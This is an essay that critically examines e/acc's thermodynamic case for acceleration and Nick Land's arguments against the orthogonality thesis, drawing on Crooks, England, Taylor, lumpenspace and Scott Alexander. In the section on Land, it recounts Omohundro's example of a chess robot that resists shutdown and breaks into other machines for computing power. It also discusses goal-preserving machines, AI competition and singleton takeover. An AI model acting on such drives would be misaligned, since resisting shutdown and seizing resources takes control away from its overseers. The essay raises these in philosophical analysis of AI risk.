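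Getting rid of heat is hard in orbit too, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators if they ran near room temperature, and all of them would have to be launched. The planned capacity is also far below Andreessen's target. If each of SpaceX's million satellites ran on 100 kilowatts, about as much as the solar panels of the International Space Station produce, they would use 100 gigawatts. This is nearly double the average power that all the world's data centres drew in 2025, but the target is 730,000 times larger.

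Orbital data centres would also supply only the intelligence half of his plan. Heating a house, driving a car or smelting steel on Earth releases heat on Earth, even if the power comes from a satellite. To use a thousand times as much energy for physical goods, people would have to move most of their factories into space, and probably themselves too. The next limit would be the Sun's output. Ord points out that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. Even at the speed of light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, and any steady exponential growth eventually outpaces that.

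## The argument from thermodynamics

The e/acc founders think physics already pushes civilisation up the Kardashev scale. Put in order, the loosely connected points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* make an argument of four steps:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to absorb more of that energy and release it as heat.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all cases of this process.
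3. The universe therefore favours civilisations that capture more energy.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The first step comes from Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built on a theorem by the chemist Gavin Crooks.

### Entropy, free energy and Crooks's theorem

Entropy measures how many arrangements of a thing's atoms would look the same to someone who cannot see the atoms. A drop of ink in a glass of water has fairly low entropy, because all the ink has to be in one place. Once the ink has spread out, vastly more arrangements look like the same pale blue water, so the ink practically never gathers back into a drop. The second law of thermodynamics is the general rule that total entropy tends to increase. One part of the world can still lose entropy if another part gains more, as when a fridge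 cools the food and warms the kitchen.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. A lukewarm ocean holds far more energy than a ship's fuel tank, but the ship can't run on the ocean's heat because that heat has nowhere colder to flow. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains that a change in free energy equals the work needed to make the change reversibly, which in practice means very gently. Anything rougher takes more work, and the extra is lost as heat, a loss physicists call dissipation.

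Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, considered a gas in a cylinder with a piston. In one process the piston moves in at a steady speed and squeezes the gas. In the reverse process the gas starts out squeezed and the piston moves out at the same speed. The molecules move at random, so each repetition produces a slightly different amount of entropy, and once in a while a run even reduces it. Crooks proved that

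$$\frac{P_F(+\omega)}{P_R(-\omega)} = e^{\omega}$$

- ω (omega) is an amount of entropy.
- P_F(+ω) is the probability that the forward process produces that amount.
- P_R(−ω) is the probability that the reverse process removes the same amount.
- e is about 2.718.

If ω is 1, the first probability is about 2.7 times the second, and if ω is 10, about 22,000 times. In everyday events, ω is far larger. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of billiard balls that roll to a stop and slightly warm the cloth. For a shot to run backwards, the atoms in the cloth would have to return that heat to the balls at just the right moments. For an ordinary shot, ω is around 10²⁰.

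*Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem and recovery of RNA folding free energies* describes a laboratory test of the theorem. Researchers used laser beams to repeatedly pull open a small folded RNA molecule and then let it refold. The work they measured during unfolding and refolding fitted Crooks's formula.

However, Crooks's theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. It explains why a broken egg does not reassemble, but not how likely the egg is to fall off the table. The e/acc founders compare different futures when they claim that the universe "exponentially favors" those in which matter turns more free energy into entropy. Suppose one event produces 10 units of entropy, and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening and a one-in-22-billion chance of running backwards. Another produces 2 units, and has a 50 per cent chance of happening and a 7 per cent chance of running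 backwards. Both fit the formula, but the event that produces less entropy is half a million times as likely.

### The cost of making a copy

England first used this kind of reasoning to work out how much heat a living thing must give off when it reproduces. The reverse of a bacterium dividing would be two bacteria turning into one bacterium and a supply of food. This is absurdly unlikely, so the forward process must produce a lot of entropy. For a simple replicator, the bound is

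$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \geq \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where Δs is the entropy produced in making one copy, g is the rate at which the replicator copies itself, δ is the rate at which a copy falls back into its raw materials, and ln is the natural logarithm. A replicator that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time has to produce more entropy.

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, applied the bound to an RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of about four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole to copy itself, and its copying reaction releases about 10, which is just enough. DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories per mole. DNA therefore could not copy itself by the same reaction at the same speed, which fits the theory that RNA came before DNA. England also estimated that the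 bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat for its growth rate.

England's bound sets the minimum entropy that replication must produce, but producing that much entropy is not enough to make replication happen. The founders reverse this relation when they argue that life replicates because more organisms turn free energy into entropy faster, which makes replication "more optimal" thermodynamically.

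The bound may also be less informative than it looks. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, derived England's starting relation by another route and found that it rests on "serious physical ideas". Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general physics but argues that the bound does not govern how real populations grow and die. Dead bacteria decay into other things rather than back into sugar and oxygen, by a process that has no fixed relation to the one that built them. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die per generation. At that death rate, the bound requires only 7.6 units of entropy per division, while the actual amount is about 330 billion. A cell produces more than 7.6 units by splitting a single molecule of its fuel, ATP.

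### Dissipative adaptation

England's later work comes closer to what e/acc needs, because it does compare different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered a collection of particles that sits in surroundings at a constant temperature while an outside force, such as light or shaking, does work on it. They asked which of two outcomes, A or B, is more likely after a given time. Slightly simplified, their answer is

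$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \Delta\ln R + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disorder makes an outcome more likely.
- R is the probability of going back to the start along the usual routes. It is high when the barriers on the way are low, which also makes the outcome easier to reach.
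- Ψ (psi) is the average heat that the system gives off on the way there.
- Φ (phi) reflects how much that heat varies from one route to another.

This is the basis for dissipative adaptation, the hypothesis that driven matter tends to settle into arrangements that were unusually good at absorbing and dissipating energy from that particular drive. But dissipation is only one of four terms, and more of it makes an outcome more likely only if the other three do not cancel it out.

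Perunov and colleagues illustrated the effect with a particle in the middle of three hollows. With no drive, it is equally likely to hop left or right. They made the left-hand hollow and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together, so that the particle could enter easily when the barrier was low but always had the same climb to get out. If that climb is ten times the typical thermal energy, hops to the left become about 27 times as common as hops to the right, and the typical leftward hop gives off heat. Dissipation accompanies movement in one direction here, but in other cases the particle goes round in circles and gives off heat with no net movement.

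In larger systems, the mechanism is resonance. A wine glass absorbs much more energy from a singer who hits its natural pitch than from one who doesn't. Some arrangements of particles similarly resonate with an outside force, and the energy they absorb can push them over barriers that they rarely cross back. Perunov and colleagues reported a simulation in which a toy chemical mixture shifted its resonance to match the frequency of the drive, and pointed to an experiment in which silver nanorods did something similar under coloured light. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) cites work on driven fibrils that divide themselves and several studies of small quantum systems.

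The effect is real in some systems, but it isn't a general law that the most dissipative outcome occurs. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) describes driven systems that can either avoid or seek energy. In *Low-dissipation self-assembly protocols of active sticky particles* (2022), simulated particles given enough time clumped together with less dissipation by drifting than by propelling themselves. According to *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), self-propelled particles tend to form random structures unless experimenters control the dissipation.

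England himself made similar qualifications. In a 2015 article, which a commenter quotes under the LessWrong essay, he wrote that the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards", and that dissipation need not keep increasing. He has also objected to people building a worldview on his physics. In 2017 he protested in the Wall Street Journal that Dan Brown's novel *Origin* had used his theory to argue that science had made God unnecessary.

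### From particles to civilisations

The founders' argument extends from driven particles to civilisation only if life and intelligence are especially good at dissipating energy, but on the scale of a planet, life and intelligence make little difference. The Earth absorbs sunlight and radiates the energy back into space as heat, and it would do much the same if it were bare rock. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* compares the Earth with Mercury, which is much smaller but so close to the Sun that it receives about the same total sunlight. Mercury dissipates all of this energy without any life. Details such as the colour of the ground affect how much light a planet absorbs, but dark rock can absorb as much as a forest.

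Intelligence fits the thermodynamic argument even less well. A wood stove gives off about 5,000 watts and has no intelligence, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Evolution also often reduces energy use. For example, fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, which used energy and no longer helped them.

Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast anything happens. A wooden table would release a great deal of free energy by burning, but it can stand in air for centuries because it needs a flame to start the reaction. *Negative differential response in chemical reactions* (2018) similarly argues that whether structures maintained by a constant supply of energy form depends on reaction rates as well as dissipation, and not on which components are most stable. Predicting whether a planet will produce life, or a society will produce AI, therefore requires studying the chemistry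 or the society. The term R in England's equation includes those details, but hardly anyone could calculate it for a real planet.

The universe as a whole doesn't meet the conditions of the theory, because nothing outside it supplies it with energy. Even if the universe did favour entropy production, civilisations would matter little, since black holes contain far more entropy than all the stars and gas. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses the whole output of the Milky Way and prevents two small black holes from merging, to protect an inhabited system. The merger would have produced more entropy than the civilisation could in many billions of years (the essay's estimate is over three trillion). Judged by entropy production, the rescue would be a disaster that outweighed everything else the civilisation ever did.

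### Entropy or extropy

The founders avoid this conclusion by changing the measure halfway through the notes. Near the start, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, when they discuss the will of the universe, civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Only the claim about entropy is connected to England's physics. Utility is closer to what most people want from energy, but nothing in thermodynamics measures it.

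Land prefers the term "extropy", meaning the local reduction of entropy. A fridge, a living cell and a chip factory all create order inside by producing more disorder outside. The founders emphasise the disorder, while Land emphasises the order. Land's choice is better for a theory of intelligence, because it does not count bonfires or black holes as intelligent. But order is not the same as intelligence either. A salt crystal is far more orderly than a brain, and one growing in a drying puddle lowers its own entropy without solving any problem.

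Verdon has since moved some way towards Land's side. In a mid-2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, he said he wanted to maximise the capture of free energy and how long civilisation can hold itself together. His company, Extropic, designs chips that should use much less energy per calculation, which is hard to reconcile with treating dissipation as the goal. He also cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who argues that living things persist by predicting their surroundings. In Friston's theory, "free energy" is a statistical measure of how badly a system's predictions fit what it senses, and organisms reduce it. It shares a name and some mathematics with the free energy in coal, but the theory does not imply that better predictors use more fuel.

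### Fisher's theorem and regulation

The founders also use evolutionary biology to argue against regulation. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate set by its genetic variance in fitness. "Fitness" means the number of surviving offspring, and "variance" measures how widely individuals differ. The founders infer that society should keep as much variance as possible, and that regulators slow progress by suppressing it.

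Variance makes a population evolve faster only if it is heritable, a condition that the founders leave out, and only if it is variance in fitness. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave one descendant each and the other half leave three, an average of two. If the difference is genetic, three-quarters of the next generation belong to the faster type, and the average rises to 2.5. If the faster half just landed nearer the sugar, their descendants have no advantage, and the average stays at two. Variance in colour, for example, doesn't speed up evolution if colour doesn't affect survival, even in a population with a hundred different colours.

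The comparison with markets has some basis, because firms do pass on some of their methods. But a firm may grow because it makes a better product, because it has friends in government or because it dumps its waste in a river, and selection would spread all three. A ban on dumping reduces the variance in profits but may well increase the variety of ways to make the product cleanly. Selection also reduces variance as the winners take over. In a market this can lead to monopoly, which governments use competition law to prevent. Verdon himself told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. Fisher's theorem gives no reason to expect an unregulated market to close that gap.

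Hsu also objected that people worried about AI might accept plenty of variance if the risk of its going very badly wrong for humans were reduced. Verdon replied that this is impossible because disruptive innovation comes from the extreme outcomes. Some rules do limit innovation along with risk, but crash tests limit how badly a new car can fail while leaving engineers free to choose what sort of car to design. Evolution can also continue despite fatal experiments because each one usually kills a single organism and the rest of the population carries on, which could not happen after an AI experiment that killed everyone.

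### Following the will of the universe

Even if all of this were wrong and physics did favour civilisations that capture more energy, Hume's point about "is" and "ought" would still apply. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about how nutrients are recycled, but that is no reason to withhold treatment.

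Calling a tendency a "will" also creates a dilemma. If the tendency is irresistible, nobody needs to be urged to follow it, but if people can resist it, they need a reason not to resist. Verdon takes both positions on Manifold, telling Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that he started e/acc as a counterweight to AI pessimists, whose fears might bring about the future they dread.

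His more serious answer is to supply the missing value himself. He argues that pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether an organism is likely to persist, so an objective morality should drop the signals and maximise persistence directly. He then measures progress by free energy capture, because anything lifelike needs free energy to maintain itself.

The account of how pain evolved is plausible, but pain matters even when it no longer provides useful information. Nearly everyone thinks a dying patient who asks for morphine should get it, even though it won't prolong the patient's life. Persistence isn't valuable just because it can be measured, since physicists can measure temperature just as objectively and nobody wants to maximise that. Verdon doesn't keep to his own standard, since he told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, yet he opposes concentrated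 AI power partly because it would cause a lot of suffering.

### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon's best argument depends little on thermodynamics. He says people must "accelerate or die" because groups that adopt new technology gain wealth and power, while groups that refuse it fade away along with their values. Anyone who cares about the future therefore has a reason to accelerate, whatever future they want. Hsu expects that if one region slows AI down and another lets it develop freely, the second will dominate. Many societies have lost to better-armed rivals.

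This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against slowing down together. Verdon does not think a worldwide limit on AI is physically impossible. He describes a nightmare in which AI pessimists succeed, set up a world government and use AI to control everybody, and he says he would rather die than let it happen. That fear is reasonable, but it rests on the value of freedom rather than on thermodynamics, since a stable tyranny might last for a very long time.

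The claim about fading away also depends on what someone wants to preserve. Verdon thinks accelerationists are more likely to pass on their genes and ideas. But the population of the Amish, a religious group in North America that restricts modern technology, has doubled about every twenty years, while many of the most technologically advanced countries are losing population. Not everyone could follow their example, since the Amish live under the protection of a technological state.

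Acceleration can also destroy what people hoped to save. Verdon admits that a species that changes very fast loses its connection with what it used to be. For anyone who wants human beings to survive, "accelerate or die" leaves out the possibility that they accelerate and still die out.

Verdon also argues that civilisation needs to grow to survive. He contrasts an Earth that keeps accelerating and learns to deflect asteroids with one that slows down and gets hit. The notes add that most free energy lies beyond the solar system. These are good reasons to develop technology eventually, but they do little to show how fast we should do it. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so a 50-year delay would add about a one-in-two-million chance of such an impact. If going faster raised the risk of extinction from AI by more than that,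 an argument from survival would favour the delay. The founders make their case easier by contrasting acceleration with keeping civilisation in "static equilibrium", but a society can develop AI more slowly and still grow.

### "Zombie" intelligences

A civilisation might survive and capture the energy of many stars yet contain no conscious beings. The founders claim that conscious systems would outcompete "zombie" ones, but they offer no evidence for this, and the claim fits badly with the rest of their theory.

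Selection depends on what a system does. If a conscious machine and an unconscious one design equally good power stations and win the same contracts, selection favours neither. If consciousness takes extra energy or computation without improving the results, the unconscious machine has the advantage. The founders' argument therefore requires consciousness to make a machine more capable in some way that an unconscious design could not match with the same energy and computation. That could be true, and perhaps consciousness helps animals to combine information from many senses, but a machine may not need consciousness to do this.

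Elsewhere in the notes, the founders suggest that consciousness appears automatically once intelligence passes a threshold. If so, highly intelligent zombies could not exist, and conscious machines would not have to outcompete them. But this is a theory of consciousness, and the work of Crooks and England gives it no support. If it is false, the founders are left with only their unsupported claim about competition.

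Current examples don't favour that claim. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years, probably without feeling anything. Companies, which the founders call "meta-organisms", routinely outcompete individual people, and few people would say that a company has experiences beyond those of its staff. AI models attract enormous amounts of money and electricity, although nobody has established that they are conscious. Customers pay for the work the models do, and would presumably pay the same for that work from a system that wasn't conscious.

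## Land's case for intelligence as the only final goal

In posts on *Xenosystems*, many of them from 2013 and 2014, Land argued that increasing intelligence is the only final goal that can survive either honest reflection or open competition. The e/acc founders, by contrast, never quite say whether they want more intelligence for its own sake.

Land tends to treat two separate arguments as one. The argument from reflection is about what a thinking being would want after examining its own wants, while the argument from selection is about which beings will still exist after a long contest for resources. Someone could accept that reflection changes what people value and still doubt that the most reflective people win that contest.

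### The view Land attacks

Land directs both arguments at Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends. Good planning is useful for any end, so he sees nothing incoherent in a brilliant machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He even thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

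Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital's example is an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a machine could do the same planning simply because it wanted paperclips.

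Both sides accept that Omohundro drives exist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) called them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a chess-playing robot that resists being switched off and acquires more computing power to improve its play, if necessary by breaking into other machines.

Another of Omohundro's drives is to protect the final goal itself. A robot whose goal is to win at chess can predict that it will win fewer games if somebody changes that goal. Land omits this drive from his list in "Against Orthogonality" ("self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition, and creativity"), which *Of Machines and Monkeys* reproduces. It is the drive that causes him the most trouble, because if nearly every advanced mind tries to keep its existing final goal, the drives are a reason to expect many different final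 goals to last.

The drives have exceptions. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. Land could fairly answer that such machines would achieve little.

### Two pills for Gandhi

Philosophers of AI often use a story about Gandhi to explain why an agent would protect its goals. In the version in *Preference stability*, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what it does and refuses, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he doesn't want. By similar reasoning, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will not rewrite itself to drop that goal.

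Land considers this story "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", as Jessica Taylor (2024) reports in *Book Review*, a long essay on the collection of his posts. In "Will-to-Think", he proposes a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. Nobody could predict the changes, because only someone who had taken the pill would be intelligent enough to understand them. Land calls the desire to take it the "will-to-think".

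Land reduces the choice to whether we trust anything more than intelligence to tell us what is right. He claims that any answer except no is "self-destructively contradictory". Suppose Gandhi refuses the pill because he trusts non-violence more. If he arrived at non-violence by thinking, he has already relied on intelligence, and more of it would let him check his conclusion better. If he didn't, he is shielding a belief from examination. Land adds that people cannot "agree to think about it without already deciding", and that between those who accept the pill and those who refuse it, "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself".

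Land supports this argument in two other posts. In "Stupid Monsters", he argues that any advanced intelligence must be able to work on itself, so a superintelligence would examine its goal of making paperclips as well as its methods. In "Intelligence and the Good", he says that people who notice their own stupidity can accept it or try to escape it. He thinks even a confused attempt to escape is good, since otherwise "we might as well all give up now".

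This is partly right. Few adults would want to have kept the values they held at fourteen for life, and people often take weak versions of Land's pill when they go to university, move abroad or have children, knowing that the experience will change what they care about in ways they can't foresee.

But Land's argument works only if Gandhi's refusal is a refusal to think, and the computer scientist Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on Taylor's review that it need not be. Land calls the choice a "Boolean dilemma", meaning that Gandhi can only say yes or no. Wei Dai answered that Gandhi could instead look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. He could first study metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what values are, to better understand what damaging them would mean. Or he could work out which methods of doing philosophy are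 reliable before using any of them on his own values.

Taylor replied that the pill is unrealistic and that thinking hard about metaethics will in practice change a person's values. Wei Dai doubted that it would, because some people study metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide to keep the values they had. He thinks they are overconfident, but they show that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking would change anyone's values.

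Land is also wrong to claim that thinking about the pill already settles the matter. A patient can think carefully about a brain operation that might make her cleverer and change her personality, and then decline it. Using the intelligence she has doesn't commit her to every method of getting more.

The pill could also change Gandhi's values in two different ways. If greater intelligence led him to a good argument that some wars are just, the earlier Gandhi might be glad to have learned it. If the pill sharpened his reasoning but happened to destroy his capacity for pity, he would become cruel without having learned anything about cruelty. Land's description covers both cases, but only the first gives Gandhi a reason to trust the result.

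Even if we accept the argument so far, Land's conclusion doesn't follow. His question is about intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. A traveller can trust a map above every other guide to Delhi and still want to reach Delhi more than she wants the map. If Gandhi takes the pill in order to do right, then doing right is his final goal and intelligence is a means to it.

In another post, "More thought", Land answers that "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself." The best case for this is that a mind which thinks only when it can see the benefit will miss discoveries nobody could have predicted. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before the subject became useful for encryption. But a mind with other goals can understand this too. Governments pay for basic research because they expect some of it to be useful one day, and many researchers enjoy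 the work for its own sake while also caring about other things, such as their children. An agent can have intelligence as one final goal among several, or cultivate curiosity purely as a means to its other goals.

### Taylor's oblique alternative

Taylor once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. She calls "Will-to-Think" probably Land's best essay against orthogonality and says she would take the pill, but she defends a narrower claim than his. She thinks many people talk as though human values were already complete and intelligence only had to carry them out. She asks how a rabbit would prefer stars to be arranged into computers. A rabbit has preferences about grass and foxes, but none about stars. Human preferences may have similar gaps on subjects such as copying minds into computers, and people can fill them only by thinking.

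In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor takes a position between Bostrom's and Land's. On Bostrom's chart, intelligence and goals lie at right angles. Land prefers a diagonal, which Taylor states as "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." She thinks the relation is oblique, so more intelligence changes an agent's goals without determining them.

One of her arguments is that more intelligent agents tend to make their preferences more consistent, because they are better at noticing the losses that inconsistency causes. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap their juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice, leaving them with the original drink and three pence less. Economists call this a money pump. The argument counts against the strong orthogonality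 thesis, because it implies that intelligence affects an agent's goals. It also counts against Land, because consistency does not determine what an agent wants most, and a perfectly consistent agent can still want paperclips.

A second argument is that an agent's goal may no longer make sense when its ontology, or theory of what exists, changes. Someone who wants to please the spirits of the forest, then stops believing in spirits, might drop the goal or decide that it was always about looking after the trees. Paperclips may cause a similar difficulty, because it is obvious what a paperclip is at human scale, but a machine that thinks in terms of fundamental physics has to decide which arrangements of matter count as one. Taylor says nobody has found a satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into a new ontology.

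Her third argument uses a little mathematics. In the standard theory of decisions, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

where P(w) is how likely the agent thinks it is that the world is in state w, and U(a,w) is how good the agent considers the result of doing *a* in that state. Only the product of the two affects the choice. If we double P for some states and halve U for the same states, the sum doesn't change. Rescaling the probabilities so that they again add up to one doesn't change the ranking of the actions either.

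Maya thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and that getting wet would reduce her comfort by 4 units. Tom thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of rain and that getting wet would reduce his by 20. Each expects to lose 2 units by leaving the umbrella at home, so if carrying it takes away only 1 unit, both will carry it. Nobody could tell from this choice who thinks rain is more likely and who minds getting wet more. Beliefs change with intelligence, so if behaviour doesn't separate beliefs from values, it is hard to identify a distinct set of values that doesn't change with intelligence.

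Taylor rightly regards this argument as weaker than the one from consistency, because an engineer could build a machine that stores its probabilities and goals separately. She replies that such simple designs tend to break down as they grow more powerful, when some process inside the machine develops its own goals and takes over.

The oblique picture fits people better than either alternative. At Stanford, Taylor and some friends played a game of guessing one another's highest value. Most of them raised little objection to guesses such as "my family". When someone guessed "computer science" for Taylor, she didn't object. The friends were clever and spent a lot of time thinking, but they had not all arrived at the same final goal. Taylor, whose goal came closest to Land's, considers herself unusual.

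Taylor also thinks that an AI with humane goals and one that wanted paperclips would act alike for perhaps a million years, a concession to Land that I would not expect his critics to accept. In her view, both would turn most of the Earth into computers, harvest the Sun and send probes across the galaxy, and their disagreement about what to do with it all would be a matter of "luxury consumerism" in the far future. This understates how early final goals make a difference. Omohundro drives explain why an agent would want resources, but not whose resources it would be willing to take. An AI that cared about the people now alive would have a reason not to dismantle their planet in the first year, however useful the material.

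### Values built in hell

Land begins his argument from selection by claiming, in "Against Orthogonality", that nature creates final values only by the overgrowth of instrumental ones. This is plausible for many cases. For example, our ancestors benefited from liking ripe fruit because its sugar gave them energy, but people now like sweetness enough for its own sake to buy sweeteners that contain no energy.

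But if final values arise this way, then they exist, and there are many of them. That contradicts Land's other claim, that Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He might say that a taste for sweetness is not a *real* purpose, since it exists only because of what it once achieved. By the same standard, intelligence isn't a real purpose either, since animals evolved brains because brains helped them leave descendants.

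In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack rejects the inference on different grounds, saying that Land cannot know that there are no purposes beyond nature. Pollack sides with humans whether or not such purposes exist. If they do, human values may be more than tricks of evolution. If not, nothing obliges anyone to serve intelligence, and he may choose to value the health and happiness of human societies.

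Land sets out the wider theory in his post "Hell-Baked". He accepts the label "Social Darwinist" and explains it as the belief that "Darwinian processes have no limits relative to us". He argues that everything people admire, including their own intelligence, exists because countless less successful creatures died, so "everything of value has been built in Hell". He thinks these valuable traits begin to decay whenever selection pressure eases.

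Taylor finds "Hell" an exaggeration, since one creature's gain in nature need not be another's loss. More importantly, she argues that evolution is only one way of designing things, and a slow one. It produced minds, which then designed watches. Mutation and selection would never have produced watches directly in any reasonable time. An engineer can test ten bridges in a simulation and reject nine without anyone dying. This process still involves some competition, but between ideas. If it can create and preserve valuable things, then those things do not depend on carnage, contrary to Land's claim.

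### The 2026 restatement

The best recent version of the argument, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, leaves out Hell. Its pseudonymous author, lumpenspace (2026), published it on the forum LessWrong in April. Lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but argues against the idea that a mind which keeps improving itself would hold on to some crude goal it acquired in training. Among minds that compete and redesign themselves, lumpenspace expects a lasting advantage for those whose goals directly require them to become more intelligent.

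Land argues that a final goal other than intelligence puts a machine at a disadvantage. To conquer the world for the sake of paperclips, a machine would have to master physics and strategy, preserve its idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding, and reject changes to its goals that would make it more adaptable. It would also have to fend off rivals without these constraints. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument and compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. Skill can keep the pencil upright for a long time, but a small disturbance eventually knocks it over, and it can't right itself.

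A machine that pursued its goal too early could fall far behind. Suppose two equally large groups of AIs could each grow by 10 per cent a year, but one uses a tenth of its growth to make paperclips and so grows by only 9 per cent. After a century the other group would be about 2.5 times as large, and after a thousand years about 9,000 times as large.

But a machine whose goal is to maximise the total number of paperclips would not do this. It would put everything into growth until it had no dangerous rivals, and make the paperclips afterwards. Until then, its only extra work would be storing the goal and occasionally checking plans against it, which might be tiny compared with everything else it did. To a competitor it would look exactly like a machine that valued growth for its own sake. For the argument to work, either this small amount of extra work has to make the machine lose to its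 rivals, or its goal has to change by itself during the wait.

Land overlooks that valuing intelligence for its own sake also has a disadvantage. A machine with intelligence as its only final goal would keep studying whether or not the results helped it survive. A rival that did just enough research to win, and put its remaining resources into defences and copies of itself, would have the advantage. If competition eliminates every unnecessary goal, the goal most likely to remain is survival or growth, and intelligence would again be a means.

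Intelligence might sometimes not be a very important means. One commenter on lumpenspace's essay pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. Software can copy itself with almost no resources and can take useful features from competitors, so huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few highly intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to rule anything, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That is a fair answer about ants, but it doesn't apply to simple programs that change faster than the intelligent ones can respond.

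Other commenters objected that the essay doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds could be built and allows that competition makes some goals more likely than others. They are right about the thesis as Bostrom stated it, but lumpenspace is also right that people stretch it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers on AI risk for defending the modest claim about possibility and then using a much bolder one, that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship in practice. In a small poll that came up in the debate, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two.

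Another dispute concerned what a machine would do when it realised that its goal was an accident of training. In the essay, lumpenspace finds it contradictory that a mind could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice this. But a mind can notice it and not care, just as people know that parental love evolved because it spread parents' genes, and very few love their children less for knowing it.

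Human history is the essay's main evidence that goals change as intelligence grows. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, but they invented contraception, monasteries and the Large Hadron Collider. Land makes the same observation in "Stupid Monsters", adding that Moses had no more lasting success than natural selection in determining what people want. Writers who fear AI cite the same evidence to warn that developers may fail to control what goals their systems end up with. But human goals have scattered, which is a problem for Land's case. People devote their lives to chess, gardens, football clubs and God, and only a few to intelligence itself. That looks much more like Taylor's oblique line than Land's diagonal.

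### Moloch and the end of competition

The argument from selection also assumes that the competition never stops. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged this assumption in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that agrees with much of what Land says. Moloch is the ancient god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander uses the name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

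In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so no farm earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Each of the others can also gain $299 by switching off, and once they all have, they earn nothing again. No owner wanted this result, and a kind owner who kept his filter running would have gone out of business first.

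Alexander fears that competition between intelligent machines could destroy art, love and eventually consciousness in the same way, if a machine can gain an advantage by doing without them. Land forecasts something similar, but Alexander takes it as a reason to end the competition. The fish farmers can end theirs by having an inspector fine anyone without a filter. For the whole world, Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to act as a gardener, keeping any competitor from crowding out everything else.

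Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. If a singleton is possible, whoever establishes it can keep whatever goal it has, so the most competitive goal need not win. Commenters treated this as the most serious objection to the April essay, and lumpenspace agreed. The essay's answer is that the ruler would still have to repair itself, watch its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't predict, and that intelligence helps with all of these. In the later discussion, lumpenspace added that Rome and the British Empire had each dominated the world they knew, but both stagnated and broke up.

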